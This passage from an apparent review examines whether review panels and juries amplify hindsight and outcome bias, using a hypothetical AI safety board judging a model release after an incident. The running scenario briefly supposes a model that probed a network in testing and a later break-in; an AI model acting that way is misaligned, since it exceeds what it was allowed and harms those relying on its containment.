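A panel can dampen its members' bias and still be less accurate than they are. If the right verdict on the March evidence was "safe" but the break-in raises each member's chance of a wrong verdict from 0.85 to 0.95, a majority panel's chance rises from 0.973 to 0.999. The rise is smaller for the panel, but the panel is wrong more often. Condorcet's jury theorem, a classic argument that a majority does better than one voter, doesn't apply here because it assumes that voters are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. In two experiments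 on probability problems, Bottom, Ladha and Miller (2002), in *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment*, found that majority rule combined people's information well on some problems but failed to reduce their bias on the hardest ones.

### When one member can prove the answer

One member who reasons correctly about the March decision will sometimes persuade the rest of the panel. Kerr and colleagues use four conditions for this from Laughlin and Ellis, who called an answer that meets them demonstrable. The members must share a way of telling right answers from wrong ones, and they must have enough information to find the right one. Those who missed it must be able to recognise it when they hear it, and whoever has it must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

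Simple arithmetic usually meets all four conditions, and the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, meets them less perfectly. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) reports that 10–20% of people solve the task alone, while about 70% of groups solve it. If 20% of people can solve it, a random group of five has a 67% chance of including at least one person who can, so a success rate near 70% is roughly what a truth-wins scheme would produce.

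Only part of the July panel's task is demonstrable. If the board wrote down an estimate of 10% in March, a member who finds the document can settle what the board believed at the time. No document can show how a competent team would have interpreted a log with forty unusual entries. The online repetition of the heart-operation case showed that people may not even agree that outcomes shouldn't count, so a reviewer who appeals to that principle could be right and still persuade nobody.

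A group can also find a wrong answer convincing. Kerr and colleagues reproduce data from Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins on the conjunction error, the mistake of rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone. When two members of a four-person group had made the error beforehand, the group made it 69% of the time. When no member had made it, the group still did so 37% of the time, though there were only 16 such groups. The wrong answer evidently sounded better, and the people who had the right one could not demonstrate that it was right.

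Arguments from hindsight may have a similar advantage. It is quick to say "The log recorded the model probing a network, and they released it anyway", but answering requires knowing how many harmless models had done the same. If such arguments usually win, the decision scheme is asymmetric, meaning that one verdict needs much less support than the other. Kerr and colleagues modelled a strong asymmetry in groups of eleven, where nine members on the disadvantaged side prevail only 23% of the time. A panel that leans this strongly towards "unsafe" behaves much like one with a blocking rule. It amplifies the effect of an incident when few members initially favour "unsafe" and dampens it when many do.

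### Averaging numerical estimates

Some panels don't vote at all. Each member writes down a probability and the chair takes the mean. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, give a general formula for the expected squared error of such an average. When the correct figure is fixed and the members are alike in their bias and variability, it reduces to

expected squared error = *b*² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

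Here *b* is the bias that all members share, σ is the standard deviation of their individual errors around it, ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors, and *n* is the number of members. As *n* grows, (1 − ρ)/*n* shrinks towards zero, but *b*² and the correlated part of the noise stay the same.

Suppose a sound estimate of the risk before the break-in was 10%, but reviewers who know about the break-in estimate it at 25% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then *b* is 15 and σ is 20. The table gives the square root of the expected squared error, in percentage points.

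| Members | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 15.7 | 18.9 |
| No limit | 15.0 | 18.6 |

A large panel's average is a much better estimate than one reviewer's, but the outcome still shifts it by the full 15 points. Averaging therefore neither amplifies nor dampens hindsight bias in raw points. It removes most of the other error, so the bias's share of expected squared error rises from 36% for one reviewer to 92% for the average of twenty independent reviewers. Davis-Stober and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed predictions about sports bets. The crowd's members shared a bias, so their average was not especially accurate, but it was still more accurate than the individuals' predictions.

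A larger panel can also look more trustworthy than it is. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges. Their random noise meanwhile falls to 29% of one judge's, so their average is far steadier and almost as biased. Convening a second panel to check the first doesn't expose the problem if both know the outcome, because a bias that both panels share makes them agree. (AI models used as judges make correlated errors too, which, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) explains, limits what a larger bank of them can add.)

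Arbuzov's simulation of hiring measured how much employers differed in their treatment of a particular group of applicants when their interviewers leaned in different directions. Whether three interviewers averaged their scores or each held a veto hardly affected these differences, which depended instead on how alike the interviewers' biases were. This doesn't contradict the voting results, because hindsight pushes every informed panel in the same direction and the question here is how far each panel moves.

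Averaging can still amplify bias in a panel's verdict if the panel applies a cutoff to the average score. Suppose reviewers score the risk of the March release out of 100, the company calls anything above 50 unsafe, and the break-in raises the average score from 45 to 55. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, the chance that a single reviewer's score is above 50 rises from 40% to 60%. For the mean of five independent scores, it rises from 29% to 71%. The panel's score is no more biased than a single reviewer's, since the break-in adds 10 points to both on average, but the panel's mean varies less, so those 10 points change its verdict more often.

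### What discussion adds

None of these calculations requires the members to talk to each other. When members do talk, their opinions often become more extreme in the direction they already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization. Bang and Frith report that groups inclined towards risk take more risks than their members would alone, and that cautious groups become more cautious. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, found a similar pattern in more than 500 mock juries. Deliberation raised high ratings of how severe a punishment should be and lowered low ones.

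Majority rule can produce some of this without persuading anyone, as the rise from 0.60 to 0.68 in the worked example shows, but discussion can also change people's minds. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members stated their views on an issue and how often they heard others' views. Repeatedly stating a view made people's attitudes more extreme, particularly in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. Five reviewers who discuss the break-in at every meeting may become more extreme in their views this way without learning anything new.

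Polarization doesn't always amplify the effect of knowing the outcome. It does if panels that know about the break-in lean towards "unsafe" and panels that don't know about it lean towards "safe", because discussion then moves them further apart. If both lean towards "unsafe", both become harsher, and the gap between them may stay the same or narrow. Polarization may also be stronger in one direction than the other, as it was in *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017), an experiment in which groups discussed wagers. The usual theories don't readily explain this asymmetry.

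The need to agree on a single finding may matter too. *Effect of Group Means on the Probability of Consensus* (2014) reports polarization in groups that reached consensus. Groups whose members began close together but failed to agree moved in the opposite direction. Members' opinions converged in both kinds of group, and the average variance within a group fell from 12.49 to 8.79. But the groups moved further from each other, and the standard deviation between them rose from 5.40 to 7.63. A panel's unanimous report can therefore depend on who its members were as much as on the evidence they had.

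Discussion also favors information that everyone already has over facts that only one member knows. Bang and Frith describe grant panels that dwell on an applicant's track record, which all the panellists can judge, and neglect the risks of a new method, which only a specialist understands. This happens partly because a fact known to more people has more chances to be mentioned. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all five members comes up 83% of the time, and a fact known to one comes up 30%. People also seem more competent to colleagues when they say things the colleagues already know.

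In the July meeting, everyone knows about the break-in, but perhaps only the engineer who ran the tests knows that dozens of harmless models had probed networks in testing. This is perhaps the most direct way for discussion to make hindsight bias worse, because the panel is most likely to discuss the one fact it should set aside and may never hear the facts that would put it in proportion.

Early speakers can have too much influence as well. Members may go along with them to fit in, or because they assume the speakers know something. In the second case, each new supporter looks like fresh evidence to the next person, although everyone after the first two may be copying. Bang and Frith call this an information cascade. They add that junior staff often keep quiet about valid concerns when senior colleagues disagree, which has sometimes led to deaths in aircraft and operating theatres.

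Deference alone does not necessarily amplify hindsight bias. If everyone adopts the view of whoever happens to speak first, the panel is exactly as biased as one randomly chosen member, as in the proportional scheme, but it loses the benefit of the other four opinions. In the averaging formula, copying raises ρ. If ρ rose from 0 to 0.6 in the earlier example, the five-member panel's typical error would rise from 17.5 points to 22.3, compared with 25 for a single reviewer. The result is worse if an especially biased member speaks first, such as an executive who had to explain the break-in to customers.

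Conversation can also correct errors. People notice other people's biases more easily than their own, and a colleague can ask which part of an argument depends on knowing what happened in June. The psychologist Martin Kaplan argued that juries reduce bias because jurors know they shouldn't mention irrelevant matters, so deliberation mostly adds proper evidence and dilutes each juror's initial bias. Kaplan and Miller had found that mock jurors thought a defendant guiltier when his own lawyer was obnoxious than when the prosecutor was, and that this difference faded after ten minutes of deliberation. Kerr and colleagues replied that the evidence in those cases was either very strong or very weak, so most jurors already favored the same verdict. Majority rule then shrinks a bias without correcting anyone's reasoning. In a finely balanced case, deliberation should still reduce the bias if Kaplan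 is right, but should enlarge it if the jury follows majority rule.

### When the outcome changes the decision scheme

So far the outcome has changed members' first opinions while *D* has stayed the same. Kerr and colleagues call this Case 1. In Case 2, the outcome also changes how the group reaches its decision.

Their clearest example comes from McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel, who asked three-person groups to choose between a safe option and a gamble. When the choice was about gains, a lone member who preferred the safe option prevailed over two who preferred the gamble in five of six groups. When it was about losses, a lone member who preferred the gamble prevailed over two opponents in six of eight. The way the problem was described apparently determined which arguments members found convincing. The samples are tiny, and the effect did not appear in groups that communicated by computer.

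Something similar could easily happen after an AI incident. Suppose that an "unsafe" verdict takes three of the five members without a break-in but only two after one, because those two have a real event to point to and nobody wants to seem complacent. In the strong case for release, the break-in raises each member's chance of favouring "unsafe" from 0.05 to 0.15. Under a constant majority rule, the panel's chance of an "unsafe" verdict rose from 0.001 to 0.027. Now it rises from 0.001 to 0.165, so the panel amplifies the change in members' opinions instead of dampening it. Even if each member's chance were 0.15 with or without the break-in, the panel's would rise from 0.027 to 0.165, and testing each reviewer alone would find no hindsight bias.

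### Limits of the model

Kerr and colleagues restricted most of their analysis to two verdicts, but many safety panels choose among several, such as releasing, restricting, delaying or withdrawing a model, or agree on a risk score. On a longer scale, a majority scheme moves outlying scores towards the others, and its effect on the average depends on how the scores are distributed. If the distribution is symmetrical both when members know the outcome and when they don't, the scheme leaves both averages unchanged and doesn't amplify the bias. Polarization appears when the scores trail off towards the less popular end of the scale, which is common but not universal.

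The analysis also assumes that every member has had the same exposure to the biasing information. On a real panel, one reviewer may have spent June repairing the server while another has read a single headline. Such differences can reduce the panel's bias. In the 0.40 to 0.60 example, a majority panel with one member who has not heard about the break-in would reach "unsafe" with probability 0.61 instead of 0.68. In the averaging example, one uninformed and unbiased member in five would cut the shift from 15 points to 12. The calculation can handle these cases by giving each member a different *p*, but it leaves out the effect of informed members talking to the rest of the panel.

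Members' first opinions may not be independent either. Reviewers from the same company who have read the same incident report tend to start on the same side more often than the formula for π implies. Their panel then behaves more like a single reviewer, so majority rule amplifies or dampens their bias less.

*D* is the hardest thing to establish. It summarises everything that happens between the first opinions and the finding, including persuasion, fatigue and deference to the chair. A panel's written rules may be a poor guide to it, since a board that officially decides by consensus may in practice follow its majority or its most worried member. To estimate *D*, researchers have to record members' private opinions before the discussion and compare them with the verdict, over many panels. Kerr and colleagues calculate that testing whether information changes *D* in twelve-person juries would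 take at least 3,120 participants, allowing ten juries for each starting split. With the same allowance, five-member panels would take 600 people, which is feasible with students but probably far more than the number who sit on AI safety boards.

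## Laboratory comparisons of groups and individuals

Researchers can test whether groups amplify hindsight bias by comparing how much knowing the outcome shifts the judgments of groups and of individuals. The comparison doesn't require knowing the decision scheme. Only a few experiments have made it. Groups showed about as much bias as individuals in three, slightly less in one, and more in another.

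Earlier reviews cited by Kerr and colleagues gave some reason to expect groups to do better. They found that groups on average beat individuals on tasks with a clear right answer, though groups usually fall short of their best member. But those tasks were mostly arithmetic, brain teasers and memory tests, whose answers are easier to demonstrate than how likely a break-in seemed beforehand.

### Small groups judging a known outcome

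The groups in these experiments typically have two to four members, who talk for 30 to 45 minutes and then have to agree on one answer (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, *Biases in the Production and Reception of Collective Knowledge*, 2018).

Bukszar and Connolly ran the earliest test in 1988, in which strategy students judged a business case. Von der Beck reports that the bias was about as large in groups as in individuals.

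Stahlberg, Maass and two colleagues (1995) ran two experiments in *We Knew It All Along*. In the first, 379 high school students considered statements about psychological research, either alone or in small groups. Some learned whether research had supposedly confirmed or refuted each statement, then estimated how likely they would have considered it without knowing the result (the hypothetical design). Both individuals and groups moved their estimates towards the result they had read.

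The second experiment used the memory design. Seventy-two university students made a series of predictions, alone or in groups, and later tried to recall them. In between, they learned an outcome that was higher or lower than their prediction, or learned nothing. The groups showed slightly less hindsight bias, and they recalled their original predictions correctly more often. The advantage in recall was due only to the time groups spent on their first predictions, since it disappeared when the researchers held that time constant.

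People who learned the outcome recalled as many of their predictions correctly as people who didn't, which suggests that learning it did not damage their memory. Stahlberg and colleagues concluded that the outcome mainly affects the guesses people make when they can't remember. On this account, groups showed less bias because they had to guess less often, not because they were better at setting the outcome aside. For example, if guesses drift an average of 10 points towards the outcome, individuals who remember 40% of their predictions will show an average drift of 6 points across all their answers, and groups that remember 50% will show 5. A safety board can get the same benefit more easily by writing its estimates down.

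Choi and Choi (2010) found more hindsight bias in groups than in individuals. The difference appeared only when the outcome was relatively implausible, according to California State University, East Bay's *Groups more prone to hindsight says CSUEB psychology professor* (2010). It also persisted when participants had to consider how else things could have turned out, a common remedy for hindsight bias in individuals.

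Causal model theory would explain the role of plausibility if it is right that hindsight bias depends on finding a cause. Suppose that 90% of people can explain a plausible outcome but only 30% can explain an implausible one. If one member's explanation is enough to convince the others, a group of three will explain the plausible outcome 99.9% of the time and the implausible one 66% of the time. The group's advantage over an individual is about 10 percentage points in the first case and 36 in the second. Nobody has tested this account directly, but it would also explain why considering alternatives did not remove the difference, since the group would still have the explanation that convinced it.

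A strict majority rule would dampen hindsight bias about an implausible outcome, because few members would start out thinking the outcome had been likely. Choi and Choi's result looks more like a group in which one persuasive member can sway the rest. If that carries over to AI, group review could be riskier for a bizarre incident than for an ordinary one, because somebody on the panel will probably come up with an explanation that makes the bizarre incident look obvious.

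### Writing a report together

Review panels usually produce a document as well as a verdict. The 2018 paper tested whether writing one together changes the bias. The 176 participants read eleven invented newspaper cuttings about a dam in the Spanish Pyrenees. One cutting described its state-of-the-art construction, and another reported protests about its safety. Some participants also read that the dam had collapsed in 1993 and devastated nearby villages. All participants then had 35 to 40 minutes to write a Wikipedia-style article about the dam, either alone or in groups of three using a shared online document with a chat window.

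Three raters, who did not know which writers had read about the collapse, scored each article from 1 to 5 on how strongly it suggested that a disaster was likely, inevitable and foreseeable. Articles by writers who knew about the collapse averaged 2.49, compared with 1.92 for the rest. Writing together did not detectably change this gap or the writers' own judgments of how likely, inevitable or foreseeable the collapse had been.

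The published statistics imply that there were 90 articles, 47 by lone writers and 43 by groups. Given how much the scores varied, the difference between the groups' gap and the individuals' gap has a margin of error of roughly 0.64 points either way, which is more than the whole gap of 0.57 points. Even if working in a group removed the distortion entirely or doubled it, an experiment of this size might well have missed the effect.

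The experiment is better evidence that rules against bias can fail to prevent it. The researchers told participants to follow Wikipedia's guidelines, which require neutral language and verifiable facts from reliable sources. Most writers used neutral language, and they frequently cited the cuttings. Yet the more likely and inevitable the writers thought the collapse had been, the more their articles suggested a disaster. A writer can mislead by choosing which true facts to include. For example, an incident report could quote the March log accurately but still mislead readers by giving the network probing a paragraph and leaving out the other 39 oddities.

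Oeberst and colleagues suspect their experiment understates the problem. Their participants read the cuttings before learning about the collapse, whereas people usually hear about a disaster first and look for information afterwards. The July panel's members will also already know about the break-in when they open the March log.

### What happened on Wikipedia

The same researchers also studied real articles about 33 events in the German Wikipedia, which stores every past version of a page. The events included elections, official and personal decisions, sports results, scientific discoveries and disasters. For each event, the researchers compared the last version from before it happened, the first version that mentioned the outcome, and the version from eight weeks later. Ten raters scored how strongly each version suggested that a particular event was likely to happen.

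Only the articles on disasters changed measurably on this scale. The first version after a disaster was no more suggestive than the version before it, but the version from eight weeks later was. Phrases such as "it was not surprising that" were rare throughout and did not become more common. The delay fits the idea that the bias develops only once people have an explanation as well as an outcome. Authors apparently added causes during those eight weeks. After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, for example, they updated the article on the power plant with risks of its reactor type that were already known before the accident.

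The sample included only six disasters, and no article had a single author, so the study cannot compare groups with individuals directly. Its results do contrast with the many experiments in which individuals showed hindsight bias about elections. A later comparison on a single state election found hindsight bias in the people surveyed but none in the Wikipedia articles. Thousands of strangers editing under strict sourcing rules may therefore show less hindsight bias than individuals on some subjects, though it isn't clear whether the rules or the number of editors explains the difference.

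Disasters may be different because they are unexpected and harmful, so people badly want to know why they happened. They also attract many new authors, who have only ever read about the subject with the outcome in mind. A serious AI incident is more like a disaster than an election in both respects. If a company forms its panel after the incident, with reviewers who had never looked at the model before, they are much like the new authors because they first study the model with the outcome in mind.

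### How a biased report affects its readers

The distortion can spread from a report to its readers. In the 2018 paper's last experiment, 135 people read about a Siberian hydroelectric station where an accident killed 75 people in 2009. One group read only general information about the station, a second also learned about the accident and its immediate cause, and a third read the later Wikipedia article. Readers of the article rated the accident as more inevitable, by 0.62 standard deviations, than people who knew only the basic facts. They also rated it as somewhat more likely and foreseeable, but those differences could have been due to chance.

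Von der Beck then had 446 people in six countries read the Fukushima article in its version from either just before the accident or eight weeks after. All of them already knew about the accident. On a scale from 1 to 11, those who read the later version rated the accident about 1.2 points more likely. They also rated it as more foreseeable but not more inevitable, the reverse of the pattern in the Siberian case. When von der Beck repeated the experiment with 144 people, reading the later version raised ratings of likelihood and foreseeability among Americans but made no clear difference among Vietnamese participants, who read it in translation.

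Some of this shift may be justified, because a reader who learns that the reactor type had known risks learns something about what people could have foreseen, and should perhaps raise their estimate. The experiments can't separate this from the effect of a one-sided selection of facts. For a panel, the selection is the bigger worry, because every member usually reads the same incident report. If its author left out the harmless oddities, all five members lack the same information, and discussion can't supply it unless one of them has seen the log.

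### Judging one's own team

Reviewers may also have a stake in the decision. In *I Knew We Would Win*, Louie, Curren and Harich (2000) studied MBA students who competed in teams in a market simulation. After learning the results, each student estimated how likely their own team, or a rival team, had been to do well.

| Result | Students judging their own team | Students judging another team |
|---|---|---|
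| Favorable | Hindsight bias | No hindsight bias |
| Unfavorable | No hindsight bias | Hindsight bias |

The students tended to see their own success and other people's failure as predictable, which suggests that they wanted to take credit and avoid blame. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham concluded from their 1991 meta-analysis that the main cause of hindsight bias is probably cognitive rather than motivational. Both explanations could be right, since motives may matter more when people judge a contest they took part in than when they read about a war in Nepal.

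Each student in this experiment answered alone, so it doesn't show what a team would have concluded together. But it suggests that who sits on a panel affects which way it errs. After the break-in, a panel made up of the March team would be inclined to call it unforeseeable, while a panel from a rival department would be inclined to think anyone could have foreseen it. After three quiet months, the March team would be the one at risk of thinking it had known the outcome all along. A panel with members from both might reach a view in between or might just argue, and Louie and colleagues' results don't show which.

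### Outcome bias has no group experiment

All of these experiments concern hindsight bias. No published experiment appears to have measured outcome bias in groups that discuss a case and reach a joint rating. Baron and Hershey tested individual undergraduates, and later researchers have mostly done the same. This is a serious gap in the evidence on review panels, because a panel can agree fully on how risky the release looked in March and still condemn it for turning out badly.

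Results for hindsight bias may not apply to outcome bias. Groups showed only one advantage, better recall of their earlier estimates, and this doesn't help a panel that already knows the odds and is rating the decision. To resist outcome bias, panel members would have to agree that the outcome shouldn't affect their rating, which some people don't accept.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give the heart-operation case to individuals and to groups of three, with each person or group reading either the good or the bad ending. They could then check whether the gap between good-ending and bad-ending ratings is larger for individuals or for groups. Adding a version with no ending would also show whether good and bad outcomes shift ratings equally.

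### Other biases

Experiments on other biases give a rough idea of what to expect. Kerr and colleagues (1996) looked for every study comparing individuals and groups on the same bias. They found fewer than 30, covering 15 biases, seven of which had only one study each. Amplification was the most common result, but it did not predominate, and they saw no general pattern.

Their summary is more favorable to groups when sorted by type of bias. It lists seven biases with mixed results, five that were weaker in groups, and three that were stronger. Groups were more likely than individuals to be swayed by sunk costs, meaning money or effort they had already spent and could not recover. They were less likely to attribute someone's behavior to personality when the situation was responsible. The entry for hindsight bias cites only Stahlberg's paper, as evidence of slightly less bias in groups, and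 omits Bukszar and Connolly's null result. The list does not include outcome bias.

Kerr and colleagues also warned that groups can look less biased than they are because studies have fewer groups than individuals. Three hundred people make 300 individual judgments but only 100 judgments in groups of three. A bias of the same size may therefore be statistically significant for individuals but not for groups, and a careless reader will conclude that discussion removed it. One study in their list had 255 degrees of freedom for its test of individuals and 30 for its test of groups (degrees of freedom roughly track the number of independent observations). Researchers should instead compare the size of the bias in individuals and groups directly, but many of the studies neither did this nor published the figures needed to do it.

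In a more recent project with larger samples, *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues ran three group experiments on biases that could push governments towards conflict. These included valuing an offer less because an opponent made it, seeing hostile intentions behind other people's actions, and taking bigger risks to avoid a loss. Groups were just as susceptible as individuals. Hierarchical groups did not differ significantly from groups of equals, and diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, though marginally more likely to disagree.

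Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups as "a panacea" for bad decisions. The research is probably the best evidence that convening a group does not remove a bias its members share. It also suggests that a company could not fix the problem by appointing a strong chair or choosing a more varied panel. But none of the biases studied involved knowledge of an outcome, so the research supports only a general expectation about hindsight.

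### Can the conflicting results be reconciled?

| Experiment | Task | Hindsight bias in groups compared with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Bukszar and Connolly (1988) | Judge a business case | About the same |
| Stahlberg and colleagues (1995), first experiment | Estimate whether research findings were true | Present in both |
| Stahlberg and colleagues (1995), second experiment | Recall earlier predictions | Slightly smaller |
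| Choi and Choi (2010) | Judge plausible and implausible outcomes | Larger, but only for implausible outcomes |
| Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2018) | Write an article about a dam | No detectable difference |

Plausibility can account for some of the disagreement. Many psychological findings sound reasonable whichever way they come out, so the first Stahlberg experiment may have contained few outcomes that a group could explain and an individual could not. The dam experiment is harder to explain this way. In a pilot study, people who had not heard about the collapse gave it a probability of only about 6%, so Choi and Choi's result might lead one to expect more bias in the groups. But an improbable event can still be plausible, and the cuttings mentioned protests about safety, which gave even a person writing alone an obvious explanation for the collapse.

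Groups did better than individuals only in the memory design, where they could pool what they remembered of their earlier estimates. This fits the finding that groups had less bias because they recalled more. The result should therefore not reassure a panel that has no earlier estimates of its own.

The remaining difference may be due to time. When Stahlberg and colleagues controlled for the time spent on the first predictions, groups no longer recalled more of them than individuals did, so a lone reviewer who spent as long on a forecast as a panel might remember it just as well. In the dam experiment, individuals and groups had the same time to write, and no difference appeared. Comparing a two-hour panel meeting with a reviewer's ten-minute assessment therefore partly measures the effect of the extra time.

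These explanations fit together fairly well, but they were devised after the results were known, so they may themselves reflect hindsight bias. The plausibility effect and the recall effect each rest on a single experiment. Groups and individuals may hardly differ, and the scattered results may be mostly noise.

Deciding between these possibilities would take far more participants than the experiments with known sample sizes had. The average hindsight effect in individuals is about 0.35 standard deviations. If groups of three shift twice as far and their answers vary as much as individuals' do, researchers would need about 256 individuals and 256 groups in each of the foresight and hindsight conditions, or roughly 2,000 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If groups shifted only 1.5 times as far as individuals, researchers would need about 8,000 people.

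## Mock juries and judges

A jury in a negligence case has much the same job as the July panel. It must decide whether someone who left out a precaution, with harm following, acted reasonably given what that person knew, or should have known, at the time. American courts often explain "reasonable" with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if the burden of the precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Suppose another week of testing in March would have cost $100,000 and would have prevented a break-in that does $1 million of damage. The company should have paid for the week if the chance of that break-in was above 10%. The jury has to estimate *P* as it stood before the harm, but it already knows that the harm occurred, because otherwise there would be no trial.

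Researchers have tested hindsight bias using whole mock cases, with witnesses, lawyers and a verdict form. In most of these experiments, participants give their verdicts alone, without deliberating.

### The drawbridge experiment

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Boats don't use the river in winter, but ice or debris could lodge under the bridge and cause a flood. The city had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch the river through the winter and raise the bridge if necessary.

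In the foresight condition, the recording was of a planning committee's hearing, and the students decided whether the city should hire the operator. In the hindsight condition, the recording was of a trial. The city had not hired an operator, and during a March thaw a barge had broken loose and jammed under the bridge with the ice. The water flooded a bakery, and its owner sued. The same actors gave nearly identical testimony in both versions. Because an operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood $1 million, the instructions set the threshold at a 10% chance of a preventable flood in any year. The judge told students in the trial versions to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

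A third group heard the trial, but the judge also warned them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently.

| Condition | Students | Wanted the operator, or held the city liable for not having one |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 25 | 24% |
| Hindsight | 26 | 57.7% |
| Hindsight with the judge's warning | 25 | 56.0% |

Most students at the trial therefore condemned a choice that about three-quarters of the students at the hearing had made themselves. The testimony suggests that the students at the hearing were closer to the truth. A meteorologist said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, or about 8%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. A flood also required a blockage in the channel, which suggests that the yearly chance of a flood was below 10%. However, an engineer had recommended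 that the city consider hiring an operator.

The warning may have worked better than it seems. With about 25 students in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the two trial groups is roughly 27 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have failed to detect an effect even if the warning removed most of the 34-point gap. Kamin and Rachlinski add that successful remedies in other studies had made people state reasons for other possible outcomes, whereas their students only had to think about them.

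Students who knew about the flood also gave it a higher probability, but this difference almost disappears once the students are sorted by verdict. Those who wanted the operator or held the city liable gave an average of 15.9% in foresight and 17.8% in hindsight, while the others gave 7.0% and 6.5%. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that students may have first decided whether the probability was above or below 10% and then picked a number near it. Members of a safety panel with a fixed risk limit could easily do the same. Their estimates would then be more like votes than measurements, and majority rule can amplify bias in those votes.

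None of the students deliberated, and even those who came in pairs had to work separately. If five-member panels were drawn from people with the same split of opinion and followed their majorities, the share of panels against the city would rise from 9% in foresight to 64% in hindsight, a shift of 55 points instead of the 34 among individual students. This is only what the decision scheme model predicts, and nobody seems to have tested it on this case.

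Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, describes other experiments with similar results. In one, by Stallard and Worthington, knowing the outcome raised the share of mock jurors who found negligence from 29% to 57%. Another, by LaBine and LaBine, included the comparison missing from the heart-operation studies. Some participants learned that a therapist's patient had become violent, some that the patient had harmed nobody, and some nothing about the outcome. Those who learned of the violence rated it as more foreseeable than either of the other groups did. Harley (2007), in *Hindsight Bias In Legal Decision Making*, reviews further research on malpractice suits and on experts.

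People can also excuse a bad procedure when its outcome is good. Kamin and Rachlinski describe an experiment by Casper, Benedict and Perry about people suing the police over illegal searches. Participants sympathised less with the person suing when the search had uncovered damning evidence, although the legality of a search doesn't depend on what it finds.

### Jurors and judges on the same case

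Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, tested punitive damages, a harsher kind of verdict that requires recklessness, meaning that the defendant consciously ignored a grave and foreseeable danger. They showed 277 people eligible for jury service a video about a railroad that had been running trains over a hazardous stretch of track. Participants in the foresight condition decided whether the railroad should obey a government order to stop. Those in the hindsight condition learned that a train had derailed and spilled detergent into a river, and decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages. Half of the participants answered as jurors and half gave their personal opinions as citizens.

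Hastie and Viscusi, in *What Juries Can't Do Well* (1998), compared these people with 95 state judges who received the same case by mail. Hastie later sent Lempert the results for each role:

| Respondents | Against the railroad in foresight | Against the railroad in hindsight | Average estimated chance of a serious accident in foresight | Same estimate in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens acting as jurors | 37% | 59% | 37% | 56% |
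| Citizens giving their own opinions | 29% | 75% | 32% | 63% |
| Judges | 15% | 25% | 20% | 36% |

Hastie and Viscusi pooled the two groups of citizens, whose verdicts against the railroad rose from 33% to 67%. They concluded that judges are less prone to hindsight bias than jurors and should therefore take over decisions on punitive damages.

Hindsight shifted the judgments of people acting as jurors much less than those of people giving their own opinions. Lempert thought the role itself might discourage hindsight bias, or that jurors might have been more careful because their decision seemed to have consequences. He also acknowledged that some of the difference might be due to chance. If the role does help, a reviewer making a formal finding may be less biased than the same person discussing the incident informally.

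The amount of damage had no effect on any measure. Some participants in the hindsight condition heard that the accident had cost $24 million, and others heard that it had cost $240,000. Repairing the track would have cost $2.3 million, so in the cheaper case the repair would have failed Hand's test even if the accident had been certain. Yet 66% of participants in that case still ruled against the railroad, compared with 68% in the expensive case. Lempert suggested that participants may have been thinking of how much damage a derailment could have done. The researchers asked them how likely an accident had been, but not how costly one had looked beforehand.

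### Lempert's objections

Lempert thought that jurors probably do show hindsight bias, but he denied that the railroad experiment had measured it. His best evidence was that the foresight and hindsight groups read different case materials. The foresight group read that most derailments do little harm and that often only one of the hundred or so cars in a train carried detergent. The hindsight group did not read this, but did learn that a court had already found the railroad negligent, which suggested that it should have foreseen the accident. The two groups also answered different questions, and someone might dislike government orders to private companies but still be willing to punish a reckless one.

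This criticism seems right. The shift from 37% to 59% combines the effects of knowing the outcome and of these other differences, and nobody can separate them afterwards. The drawbridge experiment was far smaller, but it matched its versions much more closely, so it is better evidence that hindsight changes verdicts.

Hastie and Viscusi (2002) replied in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards* that flaws in the materials could not explain the difference between judges and jurors, because both had received the same materials. That is a fair answer if the extra information affected both groups equally. But the comparison has another problem because the judges started from much lower figures. The judges' verdicts against the railroad rose by 10 percentage points and the mock jurors' by 22, but Lempert pointed out that the relative rises were 67% and 59%.

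Knowing about the accident raised the share of verdicts against the railroad from 15% to 25% among judges and from 37% to 59% among mock jurors. These increases are easier to compare as odds, which rose by a factor of about 1.9 for judges and 2.4 for mock jurors. For the average estimated chance of an accident, the odds rose by a factor of about 2.2 in both groups. By this measure, knowing about the accident swayed the judges' sense of the risk as much as the mock jurors', and the judges differed mainly in being more likely to side with the railroad to begin with. Lempert noted that the judges had enrolled in a program on law and economics, which may attract judges who favor business.

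Lempert thought that jurors might resist hindsight bias better if they discussed its danger. His objection applies to both the mock jurors and the judges, because all of them answered alone. Hastie and Viscusi accepted that the lack of deliberation was a reason for caution, but replied that research on groups "consistently supports" the view that deliberation is unlikely to cure a strong individual bias. The research is less consistent than that, but it gives little support to Lempert's suggestion.

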